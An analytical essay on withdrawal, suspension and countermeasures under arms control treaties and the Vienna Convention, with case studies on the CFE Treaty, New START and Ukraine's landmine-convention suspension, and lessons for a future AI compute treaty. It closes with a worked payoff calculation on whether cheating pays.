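# Withdrawal clauses and the enforcement of arms control treaties, with lessons for agreements on AI

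## What a withdrawal clause says and why arms control treaties have one

Arms control treaties are agreements in which states limit, reduce or give up particular weapons. Nearly all modern ones contain a withdrawal clause, an article that lets a party leave lawfully, usually after a notice period during which it must still meet all its obligations. Most of these are supreme-interests clauses, which allow a state to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests.

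These clauses matter so much because most of the treaties have no body able to punish a violator. The political scientist Koremenos (2014) points out that negotiators left punishment out of the main nuclear treaty but spelled it out in great detail in the International Coffee Agreements, which began in the early 1960s. Withdrawal has therefore often had to serve as enforcement, meaning any response that might stop or reverse a violation or make it not worth committing. Some states have left because a partner cheated and they had no better remedy, while others have left to escape a finding against them.

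People who want a treaty on artificial intelligence now face the same problem. Most drafts would cap compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems, and a state that fears falling behind will want to know how it can withdraw. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined older arms control and environmental treaties for guidance on how such an agreement might end. None of those treaties listed conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse, and their drafters had mainly provided for a single state withdrawing.

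### Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known withdrawal clause is Article X of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the NPT, five recognised nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a device before 1967, promise not to spread the weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that no state diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, the non-nuclear states get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (King's College London, 2026) counts 191 parties, including North Korea, whose exit in 2003 remains in legal dispute.

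The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets out the right to withdraw in three sentences. Each party may leave "in exercising its national sovereignty", provided that the events behind its decision are extraordinary and "related to the subject matter of this Treaty".

That formula is older than the NPT. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who later helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively, trace it in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* to Moscow in 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were then settling the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed all nuclear tests except those underground. The British and American draft listed particular situations in which a party could withdraw, such as when another party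 had broken the treaty or a country outside it had set off nuclear explosions that endangered the withdrawing state's security. The drafters had China in mind, and some American senators were likely to insist on a right to resume testing above ground if China began testing, as it did in 1964.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted a more general clause. He held that any country could drop a treaty obligation that had become contrary to its supreme interests, and he would accept no wording that hinted at China. The compromise kept his general right and added the phrase about extraordinary events. It lost a useful feature of the British and American draft, which treated withdrawal largely as a response to another state's conduct. Under the compromise wording, a state that has broken the treaty can use the same clause as a state harmed by the breach.

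The phrase "if it decides" has caused the most argument. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) quotes the lawyer Abram Chayes, who held that under the standard wording the withdrawing state alone decides whether events are extraordinary, relate to the treaty's subject and jeopardise its supreme interests. Bunn and Timerbaev disagree. They argue that the duty to give reasons implies that other parties and the Security Council may judge whether the reasons are good enough, and they find that North Korea's were not. Their view has some support in the negotiations, where Egypt's delegate denied that withdrawal should be a matter of absolute discretion. By 2005 the United States had taken the opposite view, calling withdrawal a "sovereign right".

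Chayes has the better case on the wording alone, since nothing in Article X lets anyone overrule the departing state's decision. Bunn and Timerbaev's argument is stronger when it rests on the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council act against any threat to the peace. A state that leaves the NPT and wants nuclear weapons could be such a threat, and on their reading the Council could then delay or prevent the withdrawal. But that power comes from the Charter and would exist even if Article X had never mentioned the Council. Using it also takes nine votes and the assent of all five permanent members.

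A withdrawing state must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the Security Council. The test ban treaty also required three months' notice, but not to the Council. Brazil's delegate at Geneva objected to the addition, arguing that the Council's job was peace and security, not the mechanics of leaving treaties. The United States replied that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect peace, and the Soviet delegate added that the Council could do its work better if it heard the reasons directly from the state concerned. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, three months would give Council members time to consult, find out what the withdrawal would mean and negotiate a resolution.

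The notice must also describe the events that the departing state regards as a threat to its supreme interests, another requirement that the test ban treaty lacked. This requirement has not restrained any state so far. In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, Ahlstrom examined the United States' withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and found neither explanation persuasive and no sign that having to give one had moderated either government.

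The second paragraph of the NPT's Article X provided for a conference, twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, to decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for a further fixed period. In May 1995 the parties chose to continue it indefinitely, so a state that wants to leave the treaty can no longer wait for it to expire.

### How the clauses differ

The table compares Article X with eight other clauses, based on the treaties' own articles. Notice periods are worth checking against those articles because secondary surveys sometimes get them wrong. Finke, for example, wrongly gives the NPT's as six months. The depositary is the government or official that keeps a treaty's formal papers.

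| Treaty and article | Ground for leaving | Notice period | Notice goes to | Special conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922), XXIII | None needed | Two years, ending no earlier than 31 December 1936 | The US government, which informs the others | One notice ends the treaty for every party; a conference follows |
| NPT (1968), X | Supreme interests | Three months | All parties and the Security Council | Statement of the events |
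| ABM Treaty (1972), XV | Supreme interests | Six months | The other party | Statement of the events |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), XIII | Supreme interests | Three months | All parties and the Security Council | Statement of the events |
| INF Treaty (1987), XV | Supreme interests | Six months | The other party | Statement of the events |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), XVI | Supreme interests | 90 days | All parties, the convention's Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council | Statement of the events; duties under other international law, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, continue |
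| Ottawa landmine convention (1997), 20 | None needed | Six months | All parties, the depositary and the Security Council | Full explanation of reasons; no exit takes effect during an armed conflict |
| New START (2010), XIV | Supreme interests | Three months | The other party | Statement of the events |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), 17 | Supreme interests | Twelve months | The depositary | Statement of the events; no exit takes effect during an armed conflict |

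Three of these were agreements between Washington and Moscow. The ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles, the INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, and New START capped long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026. Under each, a state that withdrew had to notify only the other side, and its exit ended the treaty. Of the six with more than two members, only the Washington treaty, which capped the battle fleets of five naval powers, let a single state end the agreement for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed for all five two years later.

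Arms control treaties are unusual in requiring a state to give reasons for withdrawing. Most of the clauses that Helfer reviewed in official handbooks for treaty drafters require no justification, and a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs that names the treaty and the date. The landmine convention goes further than other arms control treaties by requiring a departing state to explain its motives in full, but it does not require those motives to involve the state's supreme interests.

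The landmine convention and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which had 74 ratifications by the spring of 2026, share a condition on armed conflict. If the departing state is at war when its notice period runs out, the treaty continues to bind it until the war ends. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 had a similar rule, under which a state that gives notice during a conflict stays bound until peace. The condition exists because war is when a government most wants the weapon it gave up. But it applies only if a conflict is under way on the day the notice period expires, so a state that sees war coming a year ahead can still leave.

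### Why states want a way out, and what it costs

Most treaties, not only those on arms control, let states leave. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70 per cent of a random sample of 234 agreements. She found escape clauses, which let a party temporarily suspend a commitment without leaving, in 19 per cent. Only 13 agreements had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. States also use withdrawal clauses. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. The number rose over the period, though he allows that this may only reflect the growing number of states and treaties.

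He explains the clauses as a form of insurance. A government that signs a treaty does not know what its rivals, its voters or its technology will look like in twenty years. If it can leave when the deal turns out badly, it risks less by joining, so more states join. For the same reason, states can accept broader and deeper commitments than they would accept permanently. The clause also helps after a state has joined, because a member whose circumstances change can leave instead of staying in and habitually breaking the rules. The test ban shows how the clause can encourage states to join. American negotiators regarded the right to withdraw as important to winning the Senate's consent, without which the treaty would not have come into force.

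Helfer also gives the case against easy exit. If leaving has few consequences, states will leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Partners who expect this will hold back from the start, because it makes little sense to spend heavily on complying with a treaty that others may abandon next year. In arms control, holding back would presumably mean keeping the weapon designs, the production line and the trained engineers in reserve, which is close to the situation the treaty was supposed to end.

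*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), a working paper in economics, models governments that cooperate while unsure of their own future politics. It finds that the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation, and that full cooperation is never the best choice. This need not contradict the insurance argument about depth of commitment, because the two compare different things. Helfer compares a treaty that has a lawful exit with one that has none. In the model, a country may renege in any case, which is closer to the position of a great power under an arms control treaty. If such a state will leave whatever the text provides, refusing it a withdrawal clause does little to make its promise firmer. Negotiators can still influence how it leaves, including how much warning it gives.

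The best-known study of these clauses, Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), examined 86 international agreements, 24 of them environmental, to see which ones had long notice periods. According to the summary in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020), notice tends to be longer when the parties have an incentive to defect, which Koremenos and Nau call an enforcement problem. Long notice removes the advantage of surprise, because a state that wants to exploit its partners' restraint has to announce its withdrawal and then keep complying while they prepare.

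Peacock and colleagues then tested whether such clauses attract members. They examined which of 619 environmental agreements states signed between 2004 and 2014, and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, though few agreements have them. The insurance argument is therefore incomplete, because governments seem to value protection against other members' sudden departure as well as their own freedom to leave. The study also found that states prefer types of withdrawal clause they have signed before, which may help to explain why a formula from 1963 appears in so many later treaties. However, it measured only signatures on environmental agreements, and a government deciding whether to give up a weapon has more at stake.

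Arms control fits this pattern badly. Few fields offer a stronger temptation to cheat, so the notice periods should be long. Yet Finke, who recommends four months for an AI treaty, puts that figure at only the 28th percentile of Koremenos and Nau's sample, and the NPT's three months can rank no higher. The most likely reason is that a notice period binds the state that has been cheated as well as the one that cheated. A state that learns its rival is building the forbidden weapon does not want to comply for two more years, and the negotiators of 1963 were thinking mainly of their own need to resume testing quickly. But a short period gives up the protection that Koremenos and Nau describe.

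### When a treaty has no withdrawal clause

Some treaties, including the UN Charter, have no exit provision. Helfer attributes the Charter's omission partly to the experience of the League of Nations, which Germany, Italy and Japan left before the Second World War, escaping even the mild sanctions it had attempted. When a treaty has no exit provision, states fall back on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make, interpret and end treaties. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, counts thirteen articles in the Convention that supply rules on ending or leaving a treaty where the parties wrote none.

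Articles 54 and 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties matter most here. Under Article 54, a party may leave a treaty as the treaty's own provisions allow, or at any time with the consent of all the parties. Article 56 covers treaties with no provision on ending or leaving. A party may not withdraw from such a treaty unless it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies the right. It must then give at least twelve months' notice, compared with three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

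The presumption against withdrawal has not stopped states that were determined to leave. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight of its allies had earlier left the World Health Organization, whose members had no express right to leave. These states returned within a few years and accepted the fiction that they had only stopped participating. Such states have often paid part of their missed dues. Some lawyers take this as proof that the ban on leaving is real. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer suspects it is instead a sign that forbidding withdrawal may not be the best way to keep states cooperating.

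When a treaty has a withdrawal clause, Article 54 of the Vienna Convention makes the clause's conditions binding. Helfer explains that a state that ignores them remains a member, so it is in breach if it stops complying. A valid withdrawal ends only future obligations, and the state still answers for violations it committed as a member. Unless the treaty or the other parties allow otherwise, a state must withdraw from the whole agreement, not just selected articles. If another party commits a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify suspending or ending the treaty, a state can act under Article 60 of the Convention without a withdrawal clause.

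## Breach, suspension and withdrawal as legal answers to cheating

A state that catches a treaty partner cheating can lawfully stop performing its own obligations in three ways. It can suspend the treaty because of the breach, which means it stops carrying out some or all of its obligations for a time while the treaty continues. It can take countermeasures, which are limited breaches of its own meant to push the violator back into compliance. Or it can use the withdrawal clause and leave permanently. These options differ a great deal in law, although they may look the same in practice because inspectors stop coming in each case. Governments have often described one as another.

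### What Article 60 allows

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (United Nations, 1969) sets the terms on which a state may suspend or end a treaty in response to a violation. It defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose.

A provision can be essential without being the treaty's central one. The commentary to the 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* explains that the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the Convention, chose the word "material" over "fundamental" because a clause that looks secondary may be the reason a state joined. In arms control, inspection clauses are the obvious examples, so a state that stays under its missile limit but turns inspectors away can be in material breach.

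In a bilateral treaty, the injured party may invoke the breach to end the treaty or to suspend all or part of it.

Responding to a breach is harder in a treaty with many members, because the response also affects the members that complied. If all the other parties agree, they may suspend or end the treaty, either for everyone or only between themselves and the violator. Ending it only with the violator amounts to expulsion. Under the NPT, unanimity would require the agreement of some 190 governments, so a single ally of the violator could block these measures. A party specially affected by the breach may act alone, but it may only suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

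That second option suits treaties that break down into pairs of mutual duties, but not treaties on weapons. Suppose that five neighbours give up a type of missile and one of them starts building it. If a threatened neighbour builds the same missile in reply, it breaks its promise to the three who have done nothing wrong. The International Law Commission added a further rule to deal with this problem, with disarmament treaties in mind. If a breach "radically changes the position of every party", any one of them may suspend the treaty towards all the others without their permission. This is the closest that general treaty law comes to a right to rearm against a cheat, but it does not let one party end the treaty, or its own membership, because of the breach.

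### Notice, objection and delay

The drafters worried about false accusations as well as cheating. In the cases they reviewed, governments that claimed a breach had often decided to drop the treaty for other reasons and wanted a pretext. Some jurists thought the injured side needed to be free to act on its own, because no international body could enforce the treaty for it. Others feared that states would denounce inconvenient treaties over trivial or invented violations. The Commission compromised by letting a state "invoke" a breach "as a ground" for action, a claim the other side may dispute. A few members wanted every such dispute to go to the International Court of Justice, but the Commission did not adopt their proposal.

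Articles 65 to 67 contain the procedure that resulted:

1. The state notifies the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why.
2. It waits at least three months, except in cases of special urgency.
3. If nobody objects, it may act, by an instrument that its head of state, head of government or foreign minister would normally sign.
4. If any party objects, the two sides must look for a peaceful settlement.
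5. If they have found none twelve months after the objection, either may ask the UN Secretary-General for a conciliation commission. Its five members have a year to report, and their conclusions bind nobody.

If the objection comes at the end of the three months and everyone then keeps to the timetable, the commission reports about two and a half years after the original notice. Only disputes about peremptory norms, the few rules from which no treaty may depart, can go to the International Court at one side's request.

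Article 65 normally requires notice and a waiting period, but a state that never gave notice may still plead the other side's breach when accused of not performing. This protects a government that had to react immediately, although it also helps one that stops complying first and looks for a justification afterwards. Under Article 45, however, a state that knows about a breach and carries on as if the treaty were in good order can lose the right to invoke that breach.

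Not every state is a party to the Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. In 1997, however, the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, and it treated Articles 65 to 67 as broadly reflecting customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the Convention. The duty to give notice and negotiate in good faith therefore applies to almost every state, though the exact time limits may not.

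### What suspension leaves in force

Suspension releases states only from performing the treaty, and only towards each other while the suspension lasts. Article 72 leaves the rest of their legal relationship in place and requires them to avoid anything that would tend to obstruct a return to the treaty. The Convention does not resolve the conflict this creates for arms control, where a state that has suspended a missile treaty may build missiles, but each one it builds makes a return harder.

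Article 72 also does not pause a treaty's term during suspension, so a suspended treaty with an expiry date still expires on that date.

Withdrawal leaves a state with far fewer duties than suspension does. The state remains liable for past breaches, but otherwise keeps only its duties under other international law, as Article 43 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties confirms. It has no duty to keep its return to the treaty possible.

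### Countermeasures

Countermeasures, which older writers called non-forcible reprisals, fall under a separate body of law, the rules on states' responsibility for wrongful acts. A state that validly suspends a treaty under Article 60 does nothing wrong by not performing it, whereas a state that takes a countermeasure breaks an obligation it still has. The other side's earlier violation excuses that breach for as long as the violation continues.

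Countermeasures are easier to justify because the earlier violation need not be material. But they must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and their purpose must be to bring the violator back into compliance. A state that takes countermeasures after misjudging the facts is itself in violation, and its mistake does not excuse it.

| | Suspension for breach | Countermeasures | Withdrawal under a supreme-interests clause |
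|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | Another party's material breach | An earlier breach, material or not, by the state it targets | That it has decided that extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests |
| Who judges | The accuser first; any party may object, leading to talks and non-binding conciliation | The state that acts, at its own risk | On the usual wording, the departing state alone |
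| How fast it works | Three months, or less if urgent; far longer after an objection | Soon after a warning to the violator | When the notice period ends, usually after three to six months |
| Whether the state can reverse it | Yes, and it must not obstruct a return | Yes; it must stop once the violator complies | Until the notice takes effect; after that it must rejoin |
| Whether the treaty survives for the others | Yes, unless all of them agree to suspend or end it | Yes, in full | Yes, though a bilateral treaty ends |

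The table shows why an injured state might prefer to leave. A state that suspends a treaty for breach must accuse a particular government of a specific violation, which that government can deny. The proof may rest on satellite pictures or intercepted messages that the accuser does not want to publish. A state that withdraws only has to report a decision about its own interests, and no objection will stop the notice period from running. An NPT member that gives notice is free of its obligations after three months, even if every other member protests. A member that claims a breach also waits three months, and one objection can then delay it for two years or more. In February 2019, having accused Russia of breaching the INF Treaty, the United States both suspended the treaty and gave notice to leave.

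The slower route of alleging a breach has advantages. The burden of making an accusation protects a treaty from invented ones, and an open dispute at least forces the accused government to answer, whereas withdrawal can leave the question of who cheated permanently unsettled. But these advantages go to the other members and to the treaty, while the injured state bears the delay.

### Suspension in practice

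Under Article 62, a state may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to end or suspend a treaty, without accusing another party of cheating. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must have removed an essential basis of their consent and radically transformed the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of an obligation to another party. The International Law Commission noted that most jurists accepted this principle only reluctantly, because circumstances are always changing and a government can easily claim that they have changed too much. The argument came up in each of the three disputes that follow.

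#### The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty

The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 1990. It capped their tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. A party could leave under a supreme-interests clause with 150 days' notice, but the treaty had no suspension clause.

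In July 2007 President Vladimir Putin decreed that Russia would suspend the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, citing exceptional circumstances that affected Russian security. Moscow complained that NATO's enlargement had put the alliance over the treaty's group limits, that the Baltic states were outside the treaty, and that the United States planned to station forces in Bulgaria and Romania. It also objected that NATO members had not ratified a 1999 update of the treaty, which they were refusing to do until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova.

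The suspension took effect on 12 December 2007, 150 days after Moscow gave notice. Russia had in effect borrowed the withdrawal clause's grounds and notice period for a step that the clause did not mention. It seems to have reasoned that a state free to leave may also do something less drastic. The Vienna Convention does not support that reasoning, since Article 57 allows suspension where the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent, and neither was the case. Russia's complaint about group limits could have supported a claim of material breach, but Moscow listed it among its political grievances.

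The NATO members went on performing the treaty towards Russia for almost four years. In November 2011 the United States stopped carrying out certain obligations towards Russia, and its allies followed, but all of them continued to apply the treaty among themselves. Article 60 allows a specially affected party to respond in much the same way. Russia stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in March 2015. It gave formal notice of withdrawal in June 2023, citing Finland's entry into NATO and Sweden's expected entry, and left on 7 November 2023. On the same day the NATO members announced that they would suspend the whole treaty. The United States argued that Russia's exit and its war on Ukraine had fundamentally altered the circumstances in which the parties had agreed to be bound. Russia had used the same argument, based on Article 62, against another treaty nine months earlier.

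In its first years, the Russian suspension could be seen as pressure, since Moscow wanted the 1999 update and talks about reviving the treaty went on until 2011. After that, it is hard to distinguish from withdrawal. Russia was free of inspections and limits for almost sixteen years, and it kept its seat in the consultative group for the first seven. Leaving openly in 2007 would have freed it just as quickly, but Russia would have lost the seat and taken the blame for ending the treaty.

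#### New START

The New START dispute began with inspections. The treaty allowed each side eighteen a year. It also provided for twice-yearly data exchanges and a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, to settle problems. Both governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a survey in the *American Journal of International Law*. When Washington tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt, arguing that American sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling. In November it postponed a meeting of the commission four days before the start and then refused to set a new date. In January 2023 the US State Department found Russia in violation on both counts.

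On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but not withdrawing. As legal grounds, the Russian Foreign Ministry accused the United States of materially breaching the treaty by exceeding its weapons limits and obstructing inspections. It also claimed a fundamental change of circumstances, saying that Washington was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat". Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits and to keep giving notice of missile launches.

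Washington replied that the suspension was invalid and that Russia was still bound by every obligation. Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, two of the treaty's American negotiators, pointed out in an argument that Lawfare took up that the treaty had no suspension clause. Article 60 applies even to treaties that do not mention suspension, however, so the better objections concern facts and procedure. The State Department rebutted each alleged American breach and said that it was ready to receive Russian inspectors. Russia's claim of changed circumstances also conflicted with the rule that a state cannot rely on its own wrongdoing, since American policy had hardened in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Finally, Russia's suspension took effect on 28 February, a week after the announcement, whereas even withdrawal under the treaty would have required three months.

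The United States had a strong case for suspending the treaty itself, because refusing inspections goes to the heart of an agreement that relies on them. It chose countermeasures instead. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four:

- On 30 March 2023 the United States withheld its twice-yearly data update, after confirming that Russia would not send its own.
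- From 1 June it withheld notifications about the status and location of missiles and launchers.
- It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and the standing clearances for their aircraft.
- It stopped providing telemetry, the flight data that a missile transmits during a test.

The fourth was hardly a countermeasure, because the treaty required the two sides to exchange telemetry only on an agreed number of launches, and they could not agree on a number while Russia refused to meet. Washington told Moscow of the measures in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia complied with the treaty. It kept to the limits on weapons, and in May 2023 it voluntarily published its overall totals.

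The measures met the legal conditions but did not work. Russian officials refused to change course at a meeting in late May 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. The US State Department still could not certify Russian compliance in its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). Reciprocity put little pressure on Russia, which lost mainly access to American data and sites that it had already shown it could do without. The United States lost more. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, reported 1,549 deployed warheads against a limit of 1,550, and after that Washington had to judge without inspectors or Russian data whether Russia remained under the limit.

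New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the one extension its terms allowed. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe the main limits for another year. President Donald Trump never formally replied, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*, and Moscow declared that neither side had any further obligations. Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated", according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

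Russia's suspension was therefore not a remedy for American cheating. The Lawfare analysis describes it as leverage over American policy on Ukraine, which fits Russia's decision to stay in the treaty and make its compliance conditional. Russia left the treaty's verification system in 2023 but, by its own account, kept to its numerical limits. The treaty was due to expire within three years, and the suspension lasted until it did, so neither government had to give notice of withdrawal.

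#### Ukraine and the Ottawa landmine convention

Russia never joined the landmine convention, so its mines violated no duty under that treaty and Article 60 did not apply. Ukraine's Foreign Ministry instead justified withdrawal by arguing that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 had given the aggressor an advantage Ukraine could not have foreseen when it joined, and that this restricted Ukraine's right to self-defence, as Ukrainska Pravda reported in *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025).

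Ukraine chose to suspend its participation in the landmine convention because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. The government's bill relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine moves to exit landmine treaty* (2025). Parliament passed the bill with 299 votes, and the suspension lasts until Russia's aggression ends, as Bereziuk reported in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*.

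Ukraine's formal notice of suspension is a single sentence, which the United Nations circulated as *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025). It refers to the Vienna Convention in general, without citing an article or giving reasons. Ukraine submitted it on 18 July 2025 and backdated the suspension to 17 July. Article 65 of the convention requires reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, three months' notice. A country under invasion can plausibly claim urgency, but Ukraine did not do so in the notice.

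Ukraine's legal argument has deeper problems. Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and the drafters of the landmine convention plainly foresaw war, because they wrote a rule to stop members leaving during one. Ukraine's Foreign Ministry also stated that Russia had been using these mines since 2014. Ukraine stayed in the convention for eleven years after that, so objectors can argue under Article 45 that it had accepted the situation. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) goes further and argues that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict at all. Article 73 of the Vienna Convention gives that view some support, because it leaves aside questions that arise from the outbreak of hostilities. Self-defence does not settle the matter either, since the right to fight back has never included a right to use every weapon.

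Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that formally objected to the suspension. The Swiss government decided to object on 15 October 2025, six days short of three months after the UN notified it. In December the parties' annual meeting rejected the suspension and reaffirmed that the convention applies at all times, including in war, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*.

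Ukraine's suspension has perhaps the weakest legal basis of the three, but it comes closest to being a real suspension, because it has a stated end and Kyiv has an evident reason to want that end to come. During the war, however, it gives Ukraine exactly the freedom that the withdrawal clause denies it, so for that period it works as an exit. Finland, which was at peace, gave ordinary notice of withdrawal in July 2025 and had left the convention by January 2026.

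## When leaving is the only penalty for cheating

None of the legal responses to a breach stops the cheating by itself. The American strategist Fred Iklé wrote about this problem in his essay *After Detection—What?* (1961), while governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. The debate then was mostly about how to detect a secret explosion. Iklé thought that even very good detection would fail to deter a government that expected to discourage, evade or withstand the other side's response.

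In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé had already listed four possible consequences for a state caught cheating. World opinion might turn against it, and the injured country might respond politically, take military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without a treaty, or go further than that.

Iklé expected little from most responses to a detected violation, according to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001). World opinion forgets quickly. Sanctions worry cautious violators more than reckless ones, and the injured government may drop them to protect policies it values more. Restoring the military balance leaves the violator no worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé summed up the violator's bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He argued that to deter cheating, the injured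 side had to be visibly ready to spend more on defence and to risk a sharper arms competition.

Withdrawal is at best restorative. It frees the injured state to build the forbidden weapon, but the state still has to pay for it and find somewhere to deploy it.

### The argument that exit replaces enforcement

Some people would reply that withdrawal is the best penalty available. Their argument has four premises:

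1. No neutral body can rule that a party has cheated.
2. The proof is often secret.
3. Even when the proof is public, the treaty prescribes no penalty.
4. Withdrawal needs neither proof nor permission.

If all four hold, leaving is the only response an injured state can count on, and each side complies because it fears the other will leave.

Bilateral treaties have no neutral party to rule on violations. The ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission and the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission were meetings of two delegations, and neither delegation could outvote the other. Larger treaties are better equipped to judge violations. The body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention can investigate alleged violations, and in 2021 its members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, after investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons.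 Getting members to care about violations is the harder problem in a large treaty. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's, because neither group felt threatened.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point to a "disclosure dilemma" that the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson identified. Publishing evidence of a violation may weaken other states' reasons to comply or make the next violation harder to detect, but keeping it secret seriously handicaps the accuser. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and Roberts recalls that it failed to convince many friendly governments. Still, an accuser only has to persuade the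 governments whose help it needs, and it can brief them in private. Roberts also notes that governments may find it easier to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing anyone, and publishing more evidence would not persuade governments that argue for that reason.

Drafters choose whether a treaty sets penalties. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars its members from selling certain chemicals to states outside it, and a proposal in War on the Rocks for monitoring AI chips would have the parties agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows. Governments can also withhold things that lie outside the treaty. In the late 1980s the United States refused to conclude new strategic arms agreements until the Soviet Union dismantled a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. Moscow agreed to dismantle it in 1989. The case, one of four examined in the National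 Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, shows that a state can sometimes get a violation reversed without leaving the treaty.

A right to respond does not guarantee that anyone will use it, however. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, openly breaching the Versailles and Locarno treaties, no party took enforcement action (Hudson Institute, *Sanctions on Iran Won't Be Cranked Back Up*).

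A state can use the withdrawal clause without proving that the other side cheated, but it needs some evidence to benefit from leaving. Its legislature must fund new weapons and its allies may have to host them, and both will ask what the other side did. Easy withdrawal also makes mistakes more damaging. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state may comply and still lose the deal.

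The four premises therefore support the narrower conclusion that, in a treaty between two great powers, leaving is the response to cheating that nobody can block. Whether the prospect of withdrawal deters cheating depends on what each side expects to happen afterwards.

### When the threat to leave deters

A simple calculation makes the conditions clearer. Arms control analysts have long weighed the chance of detection against the value of cheating. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), for example, used this approach to evaluate short-notice inspections. The calculation here leaves out probabilities and only adds up months.

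Suppose a treaty would last T months. Restraint is worth c a month to a state, and undetected cheating is worth t. Detection takes L months, after which the injured party leaves, the treaty collapses and each month is worth w. Cheating pays if

(t − c)L + (w − c)(T − L) > 0

The first term is what the cheater gains before anyone notices, and the second is what it gains or loses after the treaty collapses. For example, a five-year treaty (T = 60) might have c = 10, t = 16 and L = 12. The units are arbitrary, and only the relative values matter.

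| | w = 4 | w = 8.5 | w = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of undetected cheating | +72 | +72 | +72 |
| 48 months after the collapse | −288 | −72 | +96 |
| Net result of cheating | −216 | 0 | +168 |

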